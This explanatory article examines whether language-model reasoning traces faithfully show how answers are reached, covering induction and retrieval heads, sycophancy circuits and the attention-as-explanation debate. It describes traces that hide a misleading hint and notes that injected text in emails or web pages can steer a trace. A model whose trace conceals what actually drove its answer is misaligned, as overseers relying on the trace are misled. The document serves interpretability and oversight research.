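# Why reasoning traces can be manipulated: token copying, attention to the prompt, and the limits of chain-of-thought as a transparency signal

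## What a reasoning trace is and what it would mean to trust it

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes between a prompt and its final answer. Early users had to ask for one, with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers have routinely trained models to write long traces, and these reasoning models tend to do better on logic, mathematics and programming than models that answer straight away. People read a trace as they would a student's working, to check an answer, find where it went wrong, and judge how far to rely on the model. But writing a trace can help a model answer better even if the trace is a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

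Users often see a summary of the trace rather than the trace itself. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the unfiltered text a model emits before its solution from any later summary of it. DeepSeek's R1 shows the unfiltered text, often pages of it for a simple problem, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold theirs. A summary is a rationale, a general term for any text that presents reasons for an answer. A reader who has only the summary is one step further from the model than one who has the trace.

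A reasoning trace may not show where its conclusion came from. Suppose the prompt is "A train leaves at 3 and arrives at 7. A colleague thinks the trip takes 5 hours. How long does the trip take?" Trace A is "The train leaves at 3 and arrives at 7. 7 − 3 = 4." Trace B is "The train leaves at 3 and arrives at 7. The trip takes 5 hours." Both copy so much of the prompt that counting copied words would barely distinguish them, but only trace B takes its conclusion from the prompt, by copying the colleague's guess. A reader couldn't tell this from trace B alone, because it doesn't mention the colleague, and a model that had mistakenly counted the hours as 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 would have written the same words.

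### How a model writes a trace

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. *Transformer Explainer* (2024), an interactive guide to the architecture behind most current models, shows the phrase "Data visualization empowers" as four tokens, because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text.

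The probability of a whole text is therefore a product in which each token depends on all the tokens before it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

$$p(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{m}p(t_k\mid t_{<k})$$

Here *m* is the number of tokens in the text, $t_k$ is the token in place *k*, and $t_{<k}$ stands for everything before it.

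Grouping the tokens into a prompt P, a trace C and an answer A gives a shorter formula, which *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) uses in a slightly fuller form:

$$p(C,A\mid P)=p(C\mid P)\;p(A\mid P,C)$$

The model writes the trace from the prompt. It then writes the answer from both the trace and the prompt, which is still in its context.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) defines the state at any step of a trace as the prompt joined to all the steps before it. If the trace already contains 7 − 3 = 5, that error stays in the text from which the model calculates every later token. Kambhampati and colleagues use the same fact to deflate the moments, much emphasized by DeepSeek's developers, when R1 wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem. A person who says "aha" has usually just changed their mind. For the model, the only difference is that the next calculation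 has one more token in its input.

A single pass through a language model has a fixed number of layers and so a fixed depth of computation, which makes it poorly suited to problems that need more steps as the input grows. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that writing a trace gets round this limit, because the model records partial results that later passes compute on. They cite an idealised result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer writing t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any Turing machine for t(n) steps. The theorem concerns what such a model could compute, and leaves open whether the English sentences in a trace mean the same thing to the model as to a reader.

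Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in the text. Each position carries a vector, a list of numbers that the network's layers update in turn. At position *i*, a component called an attention head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position *j* up to and including *i*, by comparing a "query" vector from *i* with a "key" vector from *j*. The weights sum to one. The head then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights:

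$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_j\,W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix learned in training. The attention weights determine how much the head draws from each position, while $W_{OV}$ determines what information it carries over. In the train example, a head operating just after "7 −" might put most of its weight on the "3" in the prompt and carry that number forward. The formula applies the same operation to every earlier position, so any distinction between the prompt and the trace, or between the timetable and the colleague's guess, has to come from what the model learned.

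Logits are the scores that decide which token comes next. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the current position by one more matrix and gets a score $z_w$ for every token *w* in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w)=\frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

How likely one token is relative to another depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "4" is two points above the logit for "5", "4" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. Ferrando and colleagues show that each logit is a sum of contributions from every attention head and every other component. So a head that copies from the colleague's sentence could raise the score of "5" while components that carry out the subtraction raise the score of "4". The trace records only the resulting token, not these contributions.

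### Two routes from the prompt to the answer

The prompt can affect the answer in two ways, which Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) write as P → C → A and P → A in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. In the first, information passes from the prompt into the trace and from there into the answer. In the second, it bypasses the trace. Attention makes the direct route possible because the model can draw on the prompt as well as the trace when it writes its answer. The paper opens with an example in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the trace stays nearly the same and never acknowledges the hint. In the train example, this would be trace A, ending in 7 − 3 = 4, followed by the answer "5 hours".

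An answer can depend on the trace and still be wrong. With trace B, the colleague's 5 may well pass from the prompt into the trace and then into the answer. In that case the trace affects the answer by passing on the colleague's mistake.

Jia and colleagues call a trace faithful only if it meets three conditions. It must be *sufficient*, meaning that the trace alone leaves little uncertainty about the answer (the entropy H(A | C) is low). It must be *complete*, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is known (I(P; A | C) is close to zero). And it must be *necessary*, meaning that changing the trace changes the answer. A trace can be sufficient without being necessary. Trace A is sufficient, since anyone who reads 7 − 3 = 4 can guess the answer, but the model might have answered 4 without that line. Establishing necessity takes an experiment, because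 reading transcripts can't show whether the answer depended on the trace.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, had earlier described four ways the instructions, the trace and the answer can be related. They kept the question fixed and varied the instructions and suggestions around it. In a causal chain, the answer depends on the trace and not directly on the instructions. In a common cause, the instructions affect the answer but the trace does not, so the model is in effect explaining an answer it reached some other way. In full connection, both the instructions and the trace affect the answer directly, and in isolation, neither does. The same model can show different structures on different tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, showed a causal chain on grade-school word problems and a common cause on the addition of long numbers. These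 classifications rest on significance tests, so an effect recorded as absent may only be weak.

The design of a system also determines which routes exist. In the most common form of two-stage output, a single model writes a rationale and then an answer, and both routes are open. Many reasoning models add a stage by writing a long stretch of "thinking" before a tidier set of visible steps and the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the causal diagrams to cover this case. Scrambling DeepSeek-R1's thinking barely changed its accuracy as long as the visible steps stayed in place, which suggests that those steps already contained whatever the thinking had contributed.

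The other form uses two models in sequence. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) trained one small model to write reasoning steps and another to answer from them. The answering model still receives the question, so the direct route from question to answer remains. The paper therefore treats the trace as a mediator. The part of the question's effect on the answer that passes through the trace is the "indirect effect", and the part that bypasses it is the "direct effect". *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) describes a stricter design, in which a separately trained answering model receives the rationale and the answer options but never the question. This removes the direct route, but it lowers accuracy when the rationale leaves out something the question contained.

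### Four things a reader might be trusting

Someone who says they trust a reasoning trace could mean that it accurately describes how the model got its answer, that its argument is sound, or that writing it first made the answer more likely to be right. They could also mean only that they found it convincing.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately a rationale represents the process that produced the answer, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that a rationale can persuade people whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the rationale is faithful. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace *valid* when each step is correct under the rules of the subject and the steps agree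 with one another and with the conclusion. They recommend mechanical checks where possible, such as redoing the arithmetic or replaying a program's steps. *Usefulness* is how much more often a model is right when it writes the trace than when it does not, which a researcher can measure without reading the trace.

None of the four guarantees the others. Suppose a model really does follow the colleague, and its trace is "The colleague thinks 5 hours. So 5." This trace faithfully describes a bad procedure, but it would not persuade anyone who can see the timetable, it derives nothing, and the model's answer is still wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how a system that turns a model's internal states into text could use ordinary words as a private code. Another program could recover the states exactly from the text, but a human reader could not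 understand it.

Plausibility alone is easier to achieve. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains each decision a model has made. Its training rewards it for sounding like a person giving reasons, and nothing ties its explanations to the model's actual process. When a decision is wrong, the generator still writes a fluent argument for it, too late to improve the decision. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that language models also tend toward plausibility, because training on human text and human preferences rewards convincing explanations. They infer this from how developers train the models and do not measure how much that training reduces faithfulness.

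A trace can have validity alone. For example, a model that would have answered 4 without any trace could first write the times in binary, subtract 011 from 111 to get 100, and convert the result back. Every step is correct, but few readers would find the trace persuasive at a glance, the answer did not come from it, and it does not improve accuracy.

Usefulness without the other three properties is the only one of the four cases supported by an experiment, although it sounds the least likely. Kambhampati and colleagues report on small transformers that learned to solve mazes from examples containing a maze, a record of an algorithm's search through it, and the path the algorithm found. Models trained on examples whose search records came from other mazes still found correct paths at a high rate. A search of the wrong maze is neither a valid nor a convincing derivation of the path, and it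 is hard to see how it could describe how the model found that path.

In everyday use, it is dangerous to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who consults a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind the judge could receive, because it could lead the judge to rely on reasons the program never used.

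Even a careful reader can misjudge how much a step in a reasoning trace matters. Du and colleagues compared two steps from a single trace on a competition geometry problem. In both, the model briefly proposes to check for an error, first in the problem setup and then in the coordinates of a point. The researchers restarted the model many times from just before and just after each step and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The check on the setup made no difference. The check on the coordinates uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer, which was correct, from about 52% to about 94%. The two remarks look equally important, so a reader could not have seen this difference from their wording. The comparison measures how much a step moved the model towards its answer, which is narrower than faithfulness.

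Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether users make better decisions with explanations than without. They describe an imaginary system that supposedly highlights the words behind each of its decisions. It actually highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance improves, even though the highlights never show how the system reached its decisions.

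Researchers can test for consequences that a faithful rationale ought to have, but they have to settle for degrees of faithfulness. Any explanation in words is shorter than the process it describes and so leaves something out, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will find a perfectly faithful one. They suggest asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. There is still no settled way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that existing tests are proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that their results can vary across tasks and models. It therefore helps to know which test was used when someone reports that a trace is faithful.

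### Three places to manipulate a trace

Manipulating a trace means changing its contents while the correct answer to the question stays the same. Most tests of faithfulness do this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident or through malice.

The prompt is the easiest place to intervene. Bao and colleagues added the sentence "I think the correct answer is" with a wrong answer filled in. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a guess by "a Stanford professor", and the guess was right three times in four. The colleague's remark in the train example works in the same way. Someone can add such a remark without access to the model if they can change text that ends up in the prompt, such as an email or a web page that a user pastes in.

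To edit a trace, an experimenter stops the model once the trace is complete, changes the text, and lets the model write its answer from the changed version. Bao and colleagues replaced the numbers in mathematical traces with random digits, and in logic problems they negated the last third of the assertions. Other experimenters cut the trace short or insert mistakes, as Agarwal and colleagues describe. Paul and colleagues used traces from neighbouring questions. For example, the model might have to say whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan after being given a trace about Poseidon and Neptune, who are both gods of the sea. In the train example, an experimenter could change 7 − 3 = 4 to 7 − 3 = 5 and see which number the model gives as its answer.

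The internal state is the set of vectors inside the network while it runs, and changing it does not alter the existing text. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) used pairs of arithmetic questions that differ only in their numbers, changed the activations of individual components, and measured how much the probabilities of the two results changed. In the train example, one could run the model on a prompt in which the train arrives at 9, take the vectors that represent the arrival time, and insert them into a run on the original prompt, in which it arrives at 7. If the model then wrote 7 − 3 = 6, the subtraction would be using the arrival time from the inserted vectors, even though the prompt still read 7. Jia and colleagues also alter internal vectors, but during training. They shift the prompt's vectors in the direction that most harms the model's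 performance, so that it learns to depend less on the prompt and more on the trace.

A change to the prompt can affect the answer both directly and through the trace, so a changed answer does not by itself show whether the trace was involved. Editing the trace while keeping the prompt fixed isolates the route through the trace, and changing the prompt while keeping the trace fixed isolates the direct route. Finding the components responsible requires intervening on the model's internal state. This requires access to the model's weights, which, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, the developers of many frontier systems do not share. An outside researcher who has neither the weights nor the raw trace can change only the prompt.

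## How attention copies words from the prompt into the trace

Trace A in the train example begins by restating the prompt: "The train leaves at 3 and arrives at 7." Only attention moves information between positions, so information from the prompt can reach the trace only through attention heads.

Each head has two parts, which Ferrando and colleagues call the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. The query-key circuit determines where the head attends, by producing the attention weights $a_{ij}$:

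$$a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_{j\le i}\left(\frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is a learned matrix and *d* is the length of the head's query and key vectors. The output-value circuit, the matrix $W_{OV}$ introduced earlier, determines what the head writes. Multiplying $x_jW_{OV}$ by the model's last matrix, which produces the logits, shows how much the head would directly raise or lower each token's logit if it put all its attention weight on position *j*. The logits that a copying head would raise include the one for the token at position *j*.

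A head can therefore attend strongly to the "7" in the prompt without copying it. It might write only that the token is a number, which would barely change the logit of "7". *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the abilities of individual heads back to training examples. It reports that a measure covering both where a head attends and what it writes was better at finding the examples that produce copying heads than a measure of attention alone.

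### Induction heads

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has occurred before. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A comes up again, the head attends to the earlier B (*prefix matching*) and raises B's logit (*copying*). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads as those that do both on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which are used so that phrases memorised in training can't help.

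This copying takes two heads in different layers. Suppose the prompt contains "The train leaves at" and the trace so far reads "The train". In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from "leaves" in the prompt to the word before it, and records in the vector at "leaves" that this word was "train". In a later layer, the induction head at "train" in the trace forms a query that matches positions recorded as preceded by "train". Most of its attention therefore falls on "leaves" in the prompt, and its output-value circuit raises the logit of "leaves". Once the model has written "leaves", the same two heads can promote "at".

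The next word is harder, because the prompt contains both "at 3" and "at 7". Under the definition, a head can match several recent tokens, and one that matches "leaves at" will favour "3".

The same mechanism could produce trace B. Once a trace reads "The trip takes", the only earlier "trip takes" is in the colleague's sentence, where "5" comes next. An induction head would raise the logit of "5" regardless of the timetable. This doesn't happen in trace A because the step is written as "7 − 3 =", which doesn't appear in the prompt. So the phrasing of a step can affect what gets copied into the trace. Induction is narrower than contextual entrainment, which raises a token's logit merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt, whatever came before it.

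It is less certain how much of a large model's behaviour depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed just as the models suddenly got better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, removing the heads took away much of that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, still describes the two-head circuit as sufficient in a small two-layer model and the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

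Even in small models, copying also depends on components other than attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. Removing the strongest head lowered a score for copying from context, but removing the feed-forward block in the same layer, which processes each position separately, lowered it by a similar amount or more. In the smallest model, the score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the block.

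### Retrieval heads and their score

A model often has to copy words that don't follow a repeated phrase, such as a single fact from a long document. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a "needle in a haystack" test to look for the attention heads that do this. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only from that sentence. For example, they hid a sentence saying that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco.

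They counted a head as copying a token when two things happened together. The model wrote a token from the hidden sentence, and the position to which the head gave its greatest weight was in that sentence and held the same token. If *k* is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head *h* copied, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

If the hidden sentence has ten tokens, a head that copies nine of them scores 0.9. The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and placing the sentence at ten depths.

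Only a few heads do much of this copying. In each model, 45% to 73% of the heads scored zero, and only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, Wu and colleagues' threshold for a retrieval head. Fine-tuning a model for chat or for longer texts hardly changed which heads did the copying. The scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 for models from different families.

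Retrieval heads and induction heads may overlap, but they are defined differently. An induction head responds to a local repetition, while a retrieval head copies a passage that answers a question, as Bayram (2026) explains in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*

The score measures where a head attends, not what it writes, and researchers dispute how much attention weights reveal about the cause of an output. A head could score 0.9 even if other components caused the output. Wu and colleagues therefore also masked heads, removing their contribution while the rest of the model ran as usual. With the top 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect. With only some of the retrieval heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but omit the park. With all of them masked,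 it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge in a fluent sentence.

### Masking the heads while a model reasons

In the experiment most relevant to reasoning traces, Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), MuSiQue (questions that require combining several facts) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). They masked either retrieval heads or randomly chosen heads, and had the model answer either immediately or after writing a trace.

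Masking retrieval heads markedly lowered performance when the model wrote a reasoning trace. When it answered without one, masking hardly changed performance, whichever heads the researchers masked. In the failed answers, they found that the traces had lost important facts from the question and continued with invented ones.

Wu and colleagues suggest that without a trace, the model answers from knowledge stored in its feed-forward layers and so has little need to copy. This is plausible for MMLU, which mostly tests general knowledge, but less so for GSM8K, because the numbers in a word problem appear only in the prompt. A small model gets few of these problems right without written working, so there may have been little accuracy to lose. A missing head can also cause errors at many more points when the model writes a trace, and one wrong number near the start can make everything after it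 wrong.

A later experiment shows that retrieval heads can also matter when a model answers without a trace. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, to count records scattered through a passage of about 10,000 tokens. With the models' optional written "thinking" stage turned off, certain heads attended to many records at once just before the model answered. Masking those heads changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads. So masking probably had little effect on Mistral because of the tasks and how well it could do them, not because of a general property of answering without a trace.

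With thinking on, the models listed the records one by one. Just before each item, a set of heads put much of its attention on the next record in the prompt. When the researchers masked these heads partway through a list, failures to produce the correct next item rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 when they masked random heads. Failures on the final count rose by 100 points in both models, but masking random heads also raised them by 36.7 and 56.7 points, so some of that increase was not specific to these heads.

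In this task, once the copying heads had brought every record into the trace, the models relied on those copies to get the total. Shan and colleagues kept the finished trace fixed and erased the internal vectors at the records in the prompt. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they erased the vectors at the trace instead, accuracy fell to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

Copying is therefore part of how step-by-step reasoning works. In trace A, the model can't subtract 3 from 7 until both numbers are available at the point where it does the subtraction, and copying them into the trace puts them nearby. A model that could not copy would have to reason about numbers it had made up. In trace B, the model goes wrong by copying the colleague's guess instead of copying the timetable or doing the subtraction. Masking the attention heads involved might prevent that mistake, but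 it could also prevent the model from producing trace A.

Relying on copies does have a cost, because each one can go wrong. If every lookup fails independently with probability γ, a list of *N* records is complete with probability

$$(1-\gamma)^N$$

With a failure rate of 2% per record and 20 records, the chance of no failures is about 67%. Shan and colleagues offer this as a rough explanation of why thinking helped on average at every length but still became less accurate when long passages contained many records.

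Changing the model's internal state can also change what it copies. In traces where the items had no numbers, Shan and colleagues replaced the vectors at one item in the list with the vectors from the next item. The model usually continued as if it had already listed that next item, and so skipped a record. This happened in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma. In a control that replaced the vectors with identical ones, the skip happened in no trials with Qwen and two with Gemma. The prompt still contained the missing record, and the earlier text of the trace was unchanged.

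### Copying a meaning without its words

Everything described so far involves copying exact tokens, but a trace can also copy what a passage means. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, the concept induction head, which copies whole words or names rather than one token at a time as token induction heads do.

Researchers distinguished token heads from concept heads by activation patching, which inserts a component's output from one run of a model into another. Suppose the word to copy is "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If inserting a head's output just before "w" also makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head is probably carrying the whole word. The heads also differ in where they attend. When the next word to copy is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads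 attend to "window", while concept heads attend to "ane", because a model tends to gather the meaning of a whole word at its last token.

To see what each kind of head does, the researchers gave models lists of ten words to repeat, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms. They disabled one kind at a time by replacing its output with an average. In Llama-2-7B, disabling token heads stopped the model from repeating nonsense but not from translating. Disabling concept heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms but not exact repetition. With either kind disabled, the model could still repeat ordinary English words, because the other kind was enough. Two of the three other models gave similar results, but disabling token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9B.

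With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. It turned "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and moved phrases around, while keeping most of the meaning. When given a Python loop to copy, Llama-3-8B produced a one-line list comprehension instead.

Concept heads can carry a meaning from one language to another. The researchers took the outputs of these heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child".

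A trace can therefore copy a claim from the prompt by paraphrasing it. If the trace in the train example read "The journey lasts five hours", it would share few words with the colleague's remark, but the conclusion could still have come from that remark. Counting shared words would miss this, and so would the retrieval score, which counts a token only when the model writes the same token the head attends to. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) criticizes the score on these grounds, noting that it may overlook heads that retrieve information for paraphrase or reasoning.

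The prompt can also influence an answer through heads that don't behave like token induction heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's opinion to the model's answer. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads met both conditions for an induction head, but none of them was among the ten strongest opinion heads. The opinion heads still carried the user's opinion when the user described an answer without using any of its tokens. In the train example, the colleague might say that the trip takes as many hours as a hand has fingers, and a search of the prompt for "five" would find nothing.

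### Copying heads in newer models

Studies from 2026 confirm that retrieval heads exist in newer models, but the set of heads identified depends on the detection method. Bayram found that 4% to 9% of heads in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters met a similar criterion. In one of these models, masking all 87 such heads cut accuracy on a needle test from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. However, two detection methods agreed on only 22% of the heads that either one identified in a Qwen model, and on 47% in an OLMo model.

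The heads that copy also change from token to token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, scored heads separately at each step and found that 238 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B copied at some point, but only about 13 did so at a typical step. Masking the heads that were copying at each step hurt the model's performance more than masking the same number from a fixed list of its best retrieval heads. This comparison favours the changing set, because the researchers chose it by first letting the model produce the token they then tried to prevent. They got a similar result on questions that require combining facts from several passages, using a broader measure that counts attention to relevant facts even when the model does not repeat their words.

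Another weakness of the original test is that it assumes a model answers directly. A reasoning model writes a trace first, and may paraphrase the hidden sentence there or copy it more than once. Ma and Okazaki (2026) suggest in *From Interpretability to Performance* that this could make the score less accurate for Olmo-3-7B-Think.

Ma and Okazaki also used retrieval heads to improve models, training each model to prefer its normal responses over those it gave with these heads masked. On tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 46.4 to 48.7. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 44.7 to 45.6, and did slightly better when random heads were masked instead. They attribute this to copying being less concentrated in Qwen3, so that other heads can make up for the masked ones. That would also make it harder to link a copied word in a Qwen3 trace to any particular head.

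The number of induction heads depends on the design of the model. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes models built with a separate component for copying. Godey and Artzi note that about 60% of the tokens in a widely used training corpus also appear in the roughly 4,000 tokens before them, so copying is a large part of what a language model learns to do.

Their copying component assigns a weight to each earlier position in the text. The probability it gives to a token *w* is the sum of the weights on all the positions where *w* appears. The model then mixes this with the prediction from its ordinary output layer:

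$$p(w)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(w)+\lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(w),\qquad \lambda=c\,(1-s)$$

Here *c* is the probability the ordinary layer gives to a special signal for copying, and *s* is the weight the copying component puts on a dummy position that stands for "nothing to copy". Suppose *c* is 0.75 and *s* is 0.2, which makes λ 0.6. If the ordinary layer gives "7" a probability of 0.3 and the copying component gives it 0.8, the final probability of "7" is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6.

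On short random sequences that repeat, these models copied more accurately than ordinary models with the same training, and they had 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15. The dedicated component had apparently taken over most of the copying. By contrast, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that adding layers during training, or running the same block of layers repeatedly, made models rely more on induction heads.

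Godey and Artzi's results fit their expectation that better copying would improve step-by-step reasoning. After fine-tuning, the full-attention version of their largest model scored 33.1% on GSM8K and 17.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 28.9% and 13.9% for an ordinary counterpart. But the copying component may have helped mainly by improving training in general. The models also got better at predicting tokens they did not copy, and most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers stopped the component from influencing how the rest of the network learned. It is also unclear whether the gains would carry over to models much larger than their largest, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

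With a design like this, one could calculate exactly how much of each token's probability came from the copying component and from which positions. If such a model wrote trace B, the calculation could show that the "5" came largely from the colleague's sentence. But a small share from copying would not rule out the colleague's influence, because the ordinary output layer works from internal vectors that may already contain the guess.

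## What attention weights show about the cause of an answer

Suppose a researcher records a model's attention weights as it writes trace B. Just before the model writes "5 hours", one head puts most of its weight on the "5" in the colleague's remark. It is tempting to conclude that the colleague's guess caused the answer, but that inference needs four premises:

1. The head put most of its weight on the position of the colleague's "5".
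2. The vector at that position represents the word there.
3. The position with the most weight supplies most of what the head writes.
4. What the head writes decides the answer.

The researcher has observed only that the head attended to the "5". Earlier layers may have moved information from other words into the vector at that position. The head may give a position a large weight but take almost nothing from it, or the rest of the model may outweigh the head's output.

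### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They mainly tested BiLSTMs, older recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. Each network had a single attention layer just before its output. Tasks included judging whether a film review was positive and whether a hospital record showed diabetes.

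Jain and Wallace compared a recurrent network's attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the prediction would shift if a word's vector changed slightly. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the words in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. At a τ of 0.4, two measures agree on the order of about 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The weights agreed no better with the change in the prediction when each word was deleted in turn. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the τ between weights and gradients was much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that agreement was lower in the recurrent network because its vector for each word also reflects the surrounding words.

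Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a trained network's prediction by replacing the weights and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In one negative film review, the network put most of its attention on "waste", but another set of weights that favoured "was" produced the same score. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the diabetes records, however, a few words tend to reveal the diagnosis, and changing the weights did change the positive predictions.

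In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiment that replaced the weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones for each text. A film review averages 179 words, and the classifier reduces it to one number, so many sets of weights will produce the same result. Finding another such set doesn't show that the weights the network actually used were uninformative.

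In the first of their four proposed tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks that had to give every word equal weight. They dropped two news datasets on which this made almost no difference, because attention can hardly explain predictions that don't depend on it. On the diabetes records, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They also retrained the original network from eight random starting points to see how much its attention weights varied by chance. The weights were stable for short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes. This made the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients less surprising.

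Another test put the trained network's attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes records, the simpler network scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered, and even a different network could use it.

Finally, they trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. It matched the original's accuracy on film reviews with markedly different weights. On most datasets, though, changing the weights moved the predictions further from the original's than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. The new weights also usually worked poorly in the simpler network, which scored 0.700 on film reviews with them and 0.863 with equal weights.

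Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain an answer depends on what counts as an explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, several can coexist, and judging them requires asking people. If it has to be faithful, the second network is a reason for caution, because it reached the same predictions with different attention weights. But the two networks may work differently, so each set of weights could still be faithful to its own network.

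Both studies drew their main conclusions from recurrent networks with one attention layer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only binary classification. A current language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads across many layers and writes its output token by token, so the correlations may not carry over. Attention may also matter more in other tasks. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that replacing learned weights with equal ones seriously harms machine translation, while random weights barely affect text classification. But the gap between a token's weight and its contribution follows from the attention formula, so it exists in current models too.

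### A large weight with a small contribution

Each position contributes $a_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV}$ to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that the weights $a_{ij}$ alone leave out the size of the transformed vectors $x_jW_{OV}$. If a vector is close to zero, its position adds almost nothing to the output, even when its weight is large.

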